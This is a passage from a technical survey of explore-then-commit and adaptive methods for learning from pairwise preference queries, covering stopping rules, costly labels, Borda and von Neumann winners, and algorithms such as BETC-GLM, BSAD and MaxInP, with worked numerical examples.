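queries, which is about 576 when T = 100,000. On the win-probability scale, each query has an average regret of 0.05, so exploration costs about 29. The risk of committing to the wrong reply adds at most 0.1. Because the chance of a mistake falls exponentially, the budget only has to grow with the logarithm of T:

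| Rounds T | Loss proportional to error (d = 10) | Loss proportional to squared error (d = 10) | Known 60% win rate, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 630 | 320 | 461 |
| 100,000 | 2,920 | 1,000 | 576 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,570 | 3,160 | 691 |

But the company may be wrong about the gap. Say it plans for a 60% win rate when the true rate is 70% (twice the gap) or 55% (half the gap). The next table compares the expected regret of that plan, calculated using a normal approximation for the chance of a mistake, with the regret of a plan based on the true gap.

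| True win rate | T = 100,000, planned for 60% | T = 100,000, planned for true rate | T = 10 million, planned for 60% | T = 10 million, planned for true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58 | 14 | 81 | 20 |
| 60% | 29 | 29 | 40 | 40 |
| 55% | 54 | 58 | 1,100 | 81 |

If the true gap is twice as large as expected, the company asks four times as many queries as it needs and has four times the regret, however many customers it has. If the true gap is half as large as expected, the company asks only a quarter of the 2,303 queries it needs. With 100,000 customers, this happens to do no harm on average, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose upper bound of 5.6% on the chance of a wrong choice, and the actual chance is about 0.8%. But when the choice is wrong, the company loses about 5,000. With 10 million customers, the company has 14 times the regret it should.

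*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) proves a general version of this for two options with normally distributed rewards. If the learner asks only a fraction 1 − ε of the necessary queries, its regret grows roughly as T^ε instead of log T. With a quarter of the necessary queries, regret grows as about T^(3/4). When the gap is uncertain, it is safer to assume a small one.

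### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A learner that can look at the answers as they arrive doesn't have to fix m in advance. Garivier and colleagues show that with a known gap, a *sequential probability ratio test* needs about a quarter as many queries on average as a fixed plan. The test, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, stops once the answers so far are much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. In the company's case, the hypotheses are that the first reply wins 60% of the time and that the second does. Each win multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of the winner, so the company should stop when one reply has won 29 more times than the other, which puts the odds at over 100,000 to 1. A reply with a 60% win rate gains a lead of 0.2 per query on average, so this takes about 145 queries instead of 576.

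If the gap is unknown, no fixed plan is safe, since any m is too small for some gaps. The usual solution is to keep asking until a confidence bound excludes every rival, as the Interleaved Filter does. For two options, Garivier and colleagues use a margin that shrinks faster than usual. Translated from their normally distributed rewards to comparisons, it stops after m queries if the win rate is further from one half than

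√(log(T/m) / (2m)).

The usual margin has log T in place of log(T/m). The learner can accept weaker evidence later on because a contest that is still undecided after many queries is probably close, and a wrong choice would then cost little. These are the approximate numbers of queries each rule takes when T = 100,000:

| True win rate | Fixed plan for 60% | Lead of 29 wins | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|---|
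| 70% | 576 | 73 | 88 |
| 60% | 576 | 145 | 292 |
| 55% | 576 | 288 | 934 |

The lead rule needs fewer queries, but it can be less reliable when the assumed gap is wrong. At a true rate of 55%, it picks the wrong reply about 0.3% of the time, compared with an intended error rate of one in 100,000. In simulations by Garivier and colleagues, the confidence rule did very well over short horizons, even against methods that knew the gap. Over long horizons, it has about twice the regret of the best methods that never commit.

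Stopping by confidence also improves the worst case. An option with gap Δ takes on the order of log T/Δ² rounds to rule out and adds about Δ of regret in each, or about log T/Δ in total. If the gap is too small to detect, ignoring it adds at most ΔT. Regret is largest when these two amounts are equal, at a gap of about √(log T/T), and is then of order √(T log T). For 100,000 rounds, that gap is about 0.011 and the regret is roughly 1,100. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* contrasts this √T growth with the T^(2/3) growth of a fixed exploration phase. The fixed phase does worse because its length is the same whether the poor options are slightly worse or much worse.

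### When every query has a price

This improvement relies on close comparisons being cheap. If two replies are nearly equally good, customers lose almost nothing while the company works out which is better. That no longer holds if the company has to pay people to answer. Separating two replies with a gap of Δ then takes about 1/Δ² queries at a price c each, so it costs c/Δ², while ignoring the difference still costs ΔT. The two are equal when Δ is (c/T)^(1/3), and the total is then of order

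c^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, prove that no method can avoid this growth when it has to pay for each observed reward, and that a method with a non-adaptive plan achieves it. Tucker and colleagues give content moderation as an example, where reliable labels require human judgment. In such cases, letting the answers decide when to stop doesn't improve the worst-case rate. (Nor does it when the aim is to find the Borda winner, for which Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that also grows as T^(2/3).)

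The case for asking for answers first is also stronger when they have a cost. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, show that a learner minimising regret plus the cost of observations loses nothing by requesting all its labels in an initial phase. An answer can improve only the decisions made after it, so if the rewards don't change, getting it earlier lets it inform more of them.

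If the rewards can change, the learner may never be able to stop exploring. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, study a learner that sees a context, such as who the customer is, and can pay to learn how any of its K options would have done. If the rewards are fixed and the best option leads by a clear margin in every context, the learner buys observations less and less often, and its regret grows only as log T. If the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, it has to keep buying, and the regret guarantee becomes (cKd)^(1/3) T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. One of their two methods achieves the log T growth, but its bound can be very poor when some contexts are rare.

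The price of a query, c, also changes the best query budget, m, in the earlier formula. If paid raters answer the queries and customers never see the losing drafts, the company should minimise cm + T√(d/m). With c = 0.1, T = 100,000 and ten features, the best m rises from 2,900 to about 13,600, and the total cost falls from 8,800 to about 4,100.

### When the horizon is unknown

The company may not know how many customers it will have. With the *doubling trick*, it guesses a horizon, plans for that, and starts again with twice the horizon if more customers arrive. In the T^(2/3) regime, the regret of each phase is about 1.6 times that of the one before, so the total regret is at most 2.7 times what it would have been with a known horizon. In the T^(1/2) regime, the total is at most 3.4 times as large.

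Starting from scratch is wasteful if people's preferences haven't changed. A company that planned for 100,000 customers has already asked roughly 2,900 queries. For 200,000 customers it needs about 4,600, so it can keep the old answers and ask about 1,700 more.

Doubling works badly when regret grows as log T, because each phase adds almost as much regret as the next and the total grows as the square of log T. The company can avoid this by squaring the horizon each time, from 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. Each phase then has about twice the regret of the one before, so the last phase again dominates the total.

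A learner can also spread its exploration over all the rounds. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes a rule that tries a random option in round t with a probability of about t^(−1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms, and otherwise picks the option that looks best so far. The probability is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round 1,000,000. The rule has the same T^(2/3) guarantee as a well-chosen exploration phase, and the guarantee holds in every round, so the learner doesn't need to know T in advance. But the learner never commits, so someone has to stay available to answer its occasional questions.

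### When the next answer isn't worth its cost

Another way to choose m is to consider one query at a time. In the T^(2/3) example, the 2,925th query reduces the expected loss by about 0.00001 per round, or about 1 over 100,000 rounds, which equals the query's cost. Earlier queries reduce the loss by more than they cost, and later ones by less.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, turn this idea into a stopping rule for robots. Before each question, the robot calculates

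expected information gain − cost of the question

for the possible queries and asks the one with the highest value. If even that value is negative, it stops. The cost can reflect how long a question takes to answer or how many similar ones the person has already seen.

Take the company that has narrowed its weights to (3, 2) or (3, 1), each equally likely, and can compare the slow reply with the standard one. The first such query is worth 0.160 bits. Each answer multiplies the odds between the two candidates by e, or about 2.7, and as one candidate pulls ahead, the next answer becomes less informative:

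| Net answers in favour of one candidate | Probability of that candidate | Information gain of the next query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.160 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.127 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.069 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.030 bits |
| 4 | 98% | 0.012 bits |

The company stops when one candidate is three answers ahead if the penalty per query is 0.05 bits, and four answers ahead if it is 0.02 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues present this as the optimal time to stop, but the rule evaluates only one question at a time. It can therefore stop too early if a question is worthwhile mainly because its answer would show what to ask next. Someone also has to express a person's time in bits, and there is no obvious way to do that. The rule also doesn't depend on the horizon, so a company with a thousand customers would stop at the same point as one with a million. A learner that will commit should instead multiply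 the expected improvement in its final choice by the number of rounds left. By that measure, the company should already have stopped, since both candidates favour the fast reply.

### When only the final choice counts

Many reward-learning projects have none of these problems, because they start with a fixed number of labels. Suppose the company has paid for 4,000 comparisons of drafts that no customer will see. Exploration then adds no regret, and the final error e(m) falls with every query, so the company should use all 4,000. With ten features and e(m) = √(d/m), the final choice is within about 0.05 of the best whether the company has 10,000 customers or 10 million.

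This is the *fixed-budget* version of pure exploration, also called identification. In the *fixed-confidence* version, the learner chooses when to stop and aims to reach a given error rate with as few queries as possible. The horizon doesn't matter in either version.

The learner still has to decide how to divide the budget. An even split gives each of K options only 1/K of the observations. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that when there are many options, an adaptive rule can have a much better guarantee on the final choice, because it quickly concentrates its observations on the better options.

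The type of answer also affects how much a fixed number of queries reduces regret. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024), a platform can send up to k of its T posts to expert reviewers, who reveal the best action for each post before the platform acts. If the platform learns only from those k posts, the regret of an explore-then-commit method is of order T/√k for small k, but falls to T²/k² once k exceeds about T^(2/3). For 100,000 posts and 10,000 reviews, the second rate gives a regret of 100, compared with 1,000 under the first, ignoring constants and logarithms. The reviews teach the platform which action is usually best and also give it the right action for posts where the usual one is wrong. A preference query offers only the first benefit, unless the customer receives the winning option.

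Researchers have also trained neural networks to decide when to stop. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, train one network to estimate the probability of each possible conclusion and another to choose the next query. In the fixed-confidence version, the second network can also choose to stop. During training, each query subtracts 1 from the reward, and stopping adds λ times the probability of the most likely conclusion. If λ is 100, a final query is worth asking only if it is expected to raise that probability by more than one percentage point. The training procedure adjusts λ until the system is right as often as required.

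Because the value of stopping depends only on the answers so far, the networks can also learn from points at which they didn't stop. On best-option problems and search tasks, the system did about as well as adaptive methods designed for those problems, without anyone specifying how the answers are generated. But it learns from many practice problems with known solutions, which for preference queries would have to come from simulated people. A stopping rule trained on these problems may stop too early if real people make more mistakes than the simulated ones.

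## Committing without a reward function

A reward puts all the options in one order. A group of people may have no such order, even if every person in it is perfectly consistent, as Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. Suppose the company is choosing between a fast, a detailed and a friendly reply. Of its customers, 40% rank them fast, detailed, friendly. Another 40% rank them friendly, fast, detailed, and the remaining 20% rank them detailed, friendly, fast. If each query goes to a random customer, these are the chances that the reply in each row wins:

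| | Against fast | Against detailed | Against friendly | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Detailed | 20% | – | 60% | 40% |
| Friendly | 60% | 40% | – | 50% |

Fast beats detailed, detailed beats friendly, and friendly beats fast, so no set of rewards fits.

A learner can still fit the Bradley-Terry model when no true reward exists. If it compares each pair equally often, the best fit ranks fast first and predicts that fast beats friendly 57% of the time, when fast actually loses 60% of the time. More answers won't correct this error. The ranking also depends on how often the learner compares each pair. If it compares fast with friendly ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks friendly first. If a true reward existed, the choice of queries would affect only how precisely the learner estimates it.

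### Three kinds of winner

Without a reward, the learner needs another definition of the best option.

A *Condorcet winner* beats every other option head to head. This is the most natural definition, but the example has no such option.

The *Borda winner* is the option with the highest chance of beating a random opponent. It always exists, apart from ties. In the example, it is the fast reply, with a 60% chance.

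A *von Neumann winner* is a random mixture of options, in fixed proportions, that no rival beats more than half the time. In the example, the company would send the fast reply to 20% of customers, the detailed reply to 20%, and the friendly reply to 60%. Against the fast reply, this mixture wins 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 50% of the time, and it also wins half the time against each of the other two replies.

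Dudík and colleagues show that a von Neumann winner always exists. They treat the choice as a game in which two players each pick an option and the preferred option wins. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixture of options that guarantees the value of the game, which is a 50% chance of winning because both players have the same options. This mixture is the von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture puts all its weight on it.

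Unlike the von Neumann winner, the Borda winner can change when someone adds copies of an existing option. With three extra copies of the fast reply, fast averages 54% and friendly averages 56%, because each copy is another opponent that friendly beats. This matters when the options are policies, since a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically. However, the von Neumann mixture wins only 50% of the time against a random opponent on the original list, while fast wins 60%. The Borda winner suits a company that cares about the typical comparison on its list, and the mixture suits one that wants to rule out any single alternative that most customers would prefer.

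If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the option with the highest reward is the winner under all three definitions. Wu and colleagues show that an option's shortfall in Borda score is then at most a quarter of its shortfall in reward, so any method with low regret in reward also has low Borda regret.

### Finding the Borda winner

BETC-GLM runs a fixed list of queries, fits its model once and commits to the estimated Borda winner. Wu and colleagues give features to pairs of items instead of single items, so that item i beats item j with probability σ(φ(i, j) · θ). The only requirement is that φ changes sign when the items are swapped. A linear reward is the special case in which φ(i, j) is the difference between the two items' features. But if each of the three pairs in the example has its own feature, with weights of 1.39, 0.41 and 0.41, the model reproduces the cycle exactly.

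With d features, the random warm-up takes on the order of d + log(1/δ) queries if random pairs cover all the directions reasonably well. The algorithm then queries each pair dπ/ε² times, rounded up, where π is the pair's share in the G-optimal design, ε = d^(1/6) / T^(1/3), and T is the horizon.

This second step takes about d^(2/3) T^(2/3) queries. With seven features and a million rounds, that is about 37,000, or less than 4% of the total. The design makes √(zᵀV⁻¹z) at most ε for every pair, so every predicted reward gap is accurate to within about κε√d, ignoring logarithms. Averaging these gaps over opponents doesn't increase the largest error, so the chosen item's true Borda score is below the best by at most twice this bound. Over T rounds, exploration and the final choice therefore each add regret of order d^(2/3) T^(2/3), with an extra factor of κ for the final choice.

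When the number of items K is not exponentially large in d, a longer warm-up improves the bound to (d log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For 50 features and 100 items, this more than halves the factor that depends on d. However, the improved bound holds only if T is at least of order κ⁶d^(5/2). If reward gaps can be as large as 2, κ is about 9.5 and κ⁶ alone is over 700,000.

### Why the learner has to show bad options

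Without a reward, no method can achieve a growth rate better than T^(2/3) in the worst case, as Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) prove with a simple example in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*. When a reward exists, adaptive methods achieve a better rate of √T.

Half of the K options are good and half are bad. Any two good options tie, and so do any two bad ones. A good option beats a bad one with probability 0.9, except for one good option that does so with probability 0.9 + ε, which makes it the Borda winner. The other good options have a Borda score of about 0.7, and the bad ones have about 0.3.

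Comparing good options with each other gives no information, because each wins with probability 1/2. To find the special one, the learner has to compare good options with bad ones. Each of these queries has an average regret of about 0.2, and detecting a difference of ε takes on the order of K/ε² of them. A learner that skips them will probably choose an ordinary good option and lose on the order of ε in every round, or εT in total. The problem is hardest when the regret from making these queries equals the regret from skipping them. This happens at ε = (K/T)^(1/3), where the regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). For 10 options and 100,000 rounds, ε is about 0.046 and each regret is about 4,600, ignoring constants.

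Wu and colleagues extend the example to options with features. Each good option has d yes-or-no properties, and every combination of properties occurs once. Each property raises or lowers the chance of beating a bad option by the same small amount, and the learner has to find out which properties raise it. Every algorithm has regret of order at least d^(2/3) T^(2/3) here, so BETC-GLM has the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. But the constant in the proof is small, so for six properties and a million rounds, the proof guarantees only that regret is at least a few hundred.

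The Bradley-Terry model rules out this example because two good options that tie must have the same reward, and so must do equally well against any bad option. The learner can then drop the bad options early and compare good options with each other, and each query adds less regret as the remaining options get closer to the best. In the hard example, the regret per query doesn't shrink, because every useful query has to include a bad option.

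No query can both give the learner information about the good options and avoid the loss from showing a bad one. Each round has to either explore or exploit, so separating the two is nearly unavoidable. The exploratory queries don't all have to come first, but delaying them has no advantage if preferences stay the same.

The argument also holds only with at least three options. With two, every comparison is between the best option and the other one, so exploration adds little regret when the gap between them is small.

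### When preferences change

Saha and colleagues also consider preferences that can change arbitrarily from round to round. They measure regret against the option with the highest total Borda score over all T rounds. No exploration phase is safe here, because the preferences could reverse just after the learner commits.

Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, therefore assigns every option a probability and uses these probabilities to draw both options in each query. If the first option wins, the algorithm raises that option's estimated score, by more if the pair was unlikely to be drawn. This correction makes the estimated Borda scores right on average even though some options are shown much more often than others. The algorithm then shifts its probabilities towards options with high total scores, but always reserves a small share for random choices. Its expected regret is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3)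 T^(2/3), so handling arbitrary changes doesn't worsen the rate. Wu and colleagues also give a version with features, BEXP3, whose regret is of order (d log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Committing can be safe under a weaker condition than fixed preferences. Saha and colleagues allow preferences to vary but assume that one option's average Borda score so far is always at least Δ higher than every other option's. Their method compares random pairs until one option's lower confidence limit exceeds every other option's upper limit, then commits to that option. With high probability, its regret is at most of order (K/Δ²) log T.

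An ordinary bandit method would have K/Δ in place of K/Δ², because it could gradually stop playing poor options. Dropping poor options doesn't help here, since the method needs random opponents to estimate Borda scores, and they add the same regret in every round until it commits. The method is also slow to commit. With 10 options, a gap of 0.1, 100,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, its confidence limits would typically separate only after about 280,000 rounds, so it would explore for the whole horizon.

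### How BETC-GLM did in simulations

Wu and colleagues ran each algorithm 50 times over a million rounds on two problems. One was their own hard example, with six properties and 128 options. The other used 100 historical events that crowd workers had compared in pairs. Many of the workers' answers conflicted, so no single order of the events could explain them all.

BETC-GLM and BEXP3 had lower regret than the other methods on both problems. Two of those other methods, Dueling-EXP3 and a simple explore-then-commit method, didn't use the features, so they had to learn about every option separately. BEXP3 did well on the historical events even though it assumes that the chance of winning is linear in the features and the model for that problem was logistic.

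The third rival was UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible score. Wu and colleagues paired its choices with random opponents, so its regret grew in proportion to T. The average Borda score over all options is always one half, so even when UCB picks the best option, the round loses on average the difference between the best score and one half. In the synthetic problem, the best score is 0.75, so a million rounds add at least about 250,000 in regret. Each of BETC-GLM's designed queries adds about 0.5 there, so 37,000 of them would add roughly 18,000, after which the algorithm can stop.

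The test with historical events is less realistic than it sounds, because the features were random vectors rather than facts about the events. Pairs with the same observed win rate received the same vector. Wu and colleagues then made sure that a model with these features could approximately reproduce the observed win rates. The results therefore show how useful good features are, but not whether a company could find them for its own options.

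### Choosing between policies

The best reply may depend on the customer. Someone with an urgent complaint may want a fast reply, while someone with a technical question may want a detailed one. Dudík and colleagues therefore look for a von Neumann winner among policies that pick one of K actions based on the context. The winner is a mixture of policies that no single policy in the set beats more than half the time, averaged over contexts. (A rival could still do much better for a small group of customers.)

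In one explore-then-exploit method, the learner observes a context in each of m rounds, shows someone two random actions, and records +1 if the first wins and −1 if it loses. To estimate how policy A would do against policy B without running either, it finds the rounds in which the first action was A's choice for that context and the second was B's. It multiplies each of those results by K², where K is the number of actions, because a random pair matches the two policies' choices on average once in K² rounds. All other rounds count as zero. The average over all m rounds is an unbiased estimate of A's advantage over B.

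The same answers can evaluate every pair of policies in this way. To find a mixture that no policy beats by more than a margin ε, the learner needs

m = O(K² log(N/δ) / ε²)

queries, where N is the number of policies. With 5 actions, a margin of 0.1, a million policies and δ = 0.05, this is about 42,000, ignoring constants. A billion policies would take about 59,000. If the learner then uses the mixture for the rest of T rounds, its regret is of order K^(2/3) T^(2/3) log(N/δ)^(1/3).

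The mixture is hard to compute because a table comparing a million policies with each other has a trillion entries. Dudík and colleagues avoid building the table by using a *classification oracle*, a program that finds the best single policy given the loss of each action in each recorded round. In SparringFPL, one of their two algorithms, two players compete repeatedly. Each player uses the oracle to find the policy that would have done best against all of the opponent's previous choices, with random noise added, and the final mixture is the average of one player's choices. This makes the computation possible in principle, but the bound on oracle calls is of order K⁶ log(N/δ)/ε⁴, or about 2.6 billion calls in the example with a million policies.

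Dudík and colleagues also describe an adaptive method whose regret grows only as √T, but it needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies. They argue that a fixed exploration plan is often preferable in large companies because existing systems may not be able to update the plan as answers arrive.

### Adding a penalty to the game

Lee and colleagues add a penalty on the policy, which makes the final loss proportional to the squared estimation error, even when preferences are cyclic.

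They start from features of single options, which are easier to obtain than features of pairs. The chance that option a beats option b is

μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where μ is a function such as the logistic and Θ is a matrix that the learner has to estimate. Θ is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that swapping a and b reverses the sign of the result. It also has low rank, at most 2r, so a few patterns explain all the preferences. Rank 2 is already enough for a cycle. If three options lie at equal angles around a circle and Θ measures the sine of the angle from one to the next, each option beats the next one round. If one of the features is a constant, a linear reward also gives a matrix of rank 2. With 100 features, a general skew-symmetric matrix has 4,950 free entries, but one of rank 2 has only 197 degrees of freedom.

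In the *regularised game*, each player's score is its chance of winning, minus its own penalty and plus its opponent's, each divided by η. As with the KL penalty for language models, a larger η makes the penalty weaker. The target is an equilibrium of this game, which is a von Neumann winner after penalties. The loss X of a policy is how far its score falls below one half against the opponent that lowers it most.

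Let e be the size of the error in the estimated Θ, and let D be the distance between the learner's policy and that rival. Leaving out constants, the argument has three steps:

1. The learner's policy is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so according to the estimate, no rival can beat it. X is therefore at most the error in the predicted result against the rival.
2. Every policy ties with itself, whatever Θ is. The estimate can't be wrong about a rival identical to the policy, and its error about a nearby rival is small. This gives X ≤ eD + e².
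3. The penalty is *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola. A rival that is far from the learner's policy must therefore gain a lot by moving there, or the move wouldn't be worth the penalty. This gives D² ≤ 2ηX.

Together these give X ≤ e√(2ηX) + e², so X is at most of order (η + 1)e². Without the penalty, D can be large no matter how small X is, and the bound on the loss is only proportional to e.

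For the logistic model with η = 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound on the loss is 0.004 with the penalty and 0.026 without it. Halving the error divides the bound with the penalty by four and the bound without it by about two. With η = 100, the bound with the penalty is 0.13, which is worse than the bound without it, so a weak penalty helps only once the estimate is very accurate. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but this one works for any strongly convex penalty.

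### Greedy sampling or explore-then-commit

Lee and colleagues use the quadratic bound to analyse two methods. Both need an *exploration policy* whose choices cover every direction in feature space. C_min measures how well they cover the least-covered direction, and it can't exceed 1/d.

In the explore-then-commit method, the learner draws both options from the exploration policy for a fixed number of rounds. It then estimates Θ with a penalty that favours low rank, computes the equilibrium policy, and plays it against itself in the remaining rounds. The regret is of order √(ηrT)/C_min², or r^(1/3) T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3) if the penalty is too weak for the quadratic bound to help.

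In *greedy sampling*, the learner updates its estimate after every answer and never commits. It draws the first option from the equilibrium for its latest estimate and the second from the exploration policy. The regret is at most of order ηd⁴(log T)²/C_min, and also at most of order d²√T/√C_min. The analysis doesn't use the low rank of Θ.

The next table gives the factor that multiplies √T in each bound for 20 features, η = 1 and r = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

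| Coverage | Greedy sampling | Explore-then-commit |
|---|---|---|
| As good as possible (C_min = 1/20) | 1,800 | 400 |
| Poor (C_min = 1/400) | 8,000 | 160,000 |

Explore-then-commit has a better bound than greedy sampling when coverage is good, because it uses the low rank, but poor coverage worsens its bound much more. Over a long enough horizon, greedy sampling has the better bound whether coverage is good or poor, because its other bound grows only as (log T)². But with 20 features and the best possible coverage, that bound falls below the √T bound only after tens of trillions of rounds.

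The explore-then-commit guarantee also requires a horizon of order at least κ²dr log(d/δ)/C_min⁴. For 20 features, the best coverage and δ = 0.05, this is about 19 million rounds, even without the factor κ². Lee and colleagues recommend the method when data are scarce relative to the number of features, but the guarantee can still require millions of answers.

The comparison depends even more on which options count toward regret. Lee and colleagues count only the first option in each query because only the first player's policy will eventually be used. Greedy sampling benefits fully from this, since its second option comes from the exploration policy in every round. If customers also experienced the second option, greedy sampling would have the same problem as UCB with random opponents, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. The regret of explore-then-commit would still grow at the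 same rate as before, because both options come from the final policy once it commits.

### Comparing batches of trajectories

Fitting a reward can also be worth avoiding even when one exists, because errors in the fitted reward can lead to a bad policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) proposes BSAD (Batched Sequential Action Dueling), an algorithm that finds the best action in each situation directly from comparisons.

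Comparing single outcomes can favor the action with the lower average reward. In an example from the paper, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 10 with a probability of 10% and slightly less than 1 otherwise. If the lower reward is 0.9, the risky action earns 1.81 on average, so it is the better choice. But someone who sees one outcome of each action will correctly prefer the safe action's outcome 90% of the time. A learner that picks the Condorcet winner would therefore choose the wrong action, even with unlimited answers.

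BSAD therefore shows people two batches of M trajectories and asks which batch is better on average. In this example, the risky batch wins if it contains at least one reward of 10, provided that M is at most 90. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9^M, which exceeds one half once M is 7. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best action is always the Condorcet winner if M is at least of order D²/Δ², where D is the largest possible reward of a trajectory and Δ is the smallest gap in average reward between the best action and any other. This bound is about 150 in the example, ignoring constant factors, so it can be far larger than necessary.

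The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the task:

1. Explore without a reward, so as to reach the situations at the current step as evenly as possible.
2. In each situation, choose two actions to compare with a dueling bandit algorithm. Try each action M times, following the best actions already found for all later steps, and ask someone to compare the two batches.
3. Stop when, in every situation, one action's win rate against each of the others is confidently at least one half. Record these actions and move to the step before.

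With probability of about 1 − δ, BSAD finds the best policy. The number of trajectories is at most of order

S A³ H³ M log(1/δ) / (gap × reach)²,

ignoring other logarithms. Here S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. The *gap* is how far the best action's chance of winning a batch comparison exceeds one half, and the *reach* is the probability of getting to a situation under the policy most likely to get there. The denominator uses the situation and action for which the product of the two is smallest.

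BSAD becomes an explore-then-commit method if the learner sets δ = 1/T, much as in the Interleaved Filter, and uses the resulting policy for the remaining rounds. The regret then grows as log T, but the factor multiplying log T can be very large. For 10 situations, 4 actions, 5 steps, batches of 10, a gap of 0.3 and a reach of 0.2, it is about 220 million, ignoring constants. The learner also can't prepare its questions in advance, because the answers determine which actions it compares next and when it moves to an earlier step.

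The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Every trajectory has an expected reward, even though the learner never estimates it. It doesn't have to be a sum over steps.
- One deterministic policy is the best from every situation and at every step, and each situation has a single best action.
- The learner can reach every situation with positive probability.
- The batches are large enough for the best action to be the Condorcet winner everywhere.
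- People always choose the batch with the higher average reward.

BSAD therefore can't handle a group whose preferences form a cycle, since no reward would describe those preferences. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet. In a batch of ten results from the risky action, nine might be slightly worse than the safe action and one far better. A person who counts how many results look better, instead of estimating the average, would choose the safe action. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging batches shouldn't be much harder than judging single trajectories if the batches aren't too large, but they didn't test this with people.

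The experiments used a slightly larger version of the same example. With batches of 2 or 4, BSAD settled on the worse policy, as expected from the calculation above. With larger batches, it found the best policy and did about as well as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that receives the rewards. It also outperformed REGIME and another method that infers a reward, and took 0.17 seconds per run, compared with 4.6 for REGIME. But this is a tiny problem designed to show why batches matter, so the results are weak evidence of how BSAD would compare on tasks where single comparisons already point to the right action.

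## Comparison with methods that never stop adapting

An explore-then-commit learner can't correct a mistake once it has committed, while an adaptive method keeps comparing options that might still be best. Whether the extra comparisons are worthwhile depends on how much they reduce regret and how much the answers cost to collect.

### Three ways to keep using the answers

Suppose the company has asked some queries about three replies and fitted a linear reward to the answers:

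| Pair | Estimated gap in reward | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fast over detailed | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fast over slow | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Detailed over slow | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A fixed list built by greedy selection would next compare "detailed" with "slow", regardless of people's earlier answers, because the interval for that pair is the widest. An adaptive learner can take into account that "slow" keeps losing.

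*Optimism* means judging each option by the best result it could plausibly have, which is its upper confidence bound. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, apply the idea to pairs in an algorithm called MaxInP. After a random warm-up, it repeats three steps:

1. Fit the reward to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every option that could plausibly beat each of the others, meaning that its estimated lead plus the half-width is above zero.
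3. Show the pair of remaining options with the most uncertain gap.

The slow option drops out because it trails the fast option by 0.6 even under the optimistic estimate. The detailed option stays in because it could be ahead of the fast option by 0.2, so the next query compares those two.

GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses both options together by picking the pair with the highest score, which is the sum of their estimated rewards and the full width of the interval for their gap. If slow has a reward of 0, fast and detailed score 1.2 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.1, while showing fast twice scores 2.4. Once the width for fast and detailed falls below 0.3, showing fast twice scores higher, and the learner has almost committed to fast. Comparing fast with itself reveals nothing, so the learner will compare fast with detailed again only if the available options change or the intervals,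 which widen slowly with time, become wide enough.

*Thompson sampling*, also called posterior sampling, replaces upper bounds with random draws from a probability distribution over possible rewards. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) presents an algorithm, FGTS.CDB, that draws two rewards independently in each round, shows the best option under each, and updates the distribution with the answer. With the estimates above, a random draw puts detailed ahead of fast about 12% of the time. The learner therefore compares the two in about 20% of rounds, and in most of the others it shows fast twice. If detailed wins unexpectedly, the 12% rises and the learner compares them more often.

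Plain Thompson sampling can explore too little. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) corrects this by favouring rewards under which the best option available in past rounds would have been very good. For comparisons, Li and colleagues measure how much better that option would have been than the opponent the learner showed, because only differences in reward affect the answers.

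*Elimination* drops options that have clearly lost. In the Interleaved Filter this is final, but when each customer has a different complaint, a reply that is wrong for one may be right for the next. Sta'D, the second algorithm of Saha and Gopalan, therefore starts again for every customer while keeping the earlier answers:

1. Start with all the available options and a required precision of 1/2.
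2. If the gap for some pair is less precise than required, show that pair and store the answer with the current stage.
3. Otherwise, drop every option that trails the leader by more than the required precision, halve the precision, and return to step 2.
4. When every remaining gap is known to within 1/√T, show the leader and its strongest rival.

An unexpected result in step 2 changes the estimates for every later customer who reaches that stage. An explore-then-commit learner that had already committed would not have made the query that produced this result.

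### What a single switch costs

Garivier and colleagues worked out the cost of committing in a very simple case, with two options whose normally distributed rewards the learner observes directly. Over long horizons, the lowest achievable regret is C log T/Δ, where Δ is the gap in average reward and C depends on the kind of method:

| | Never commits | Commits when the evidence is clear | Commits after a fixed number of observations |
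|---|---|---|---|
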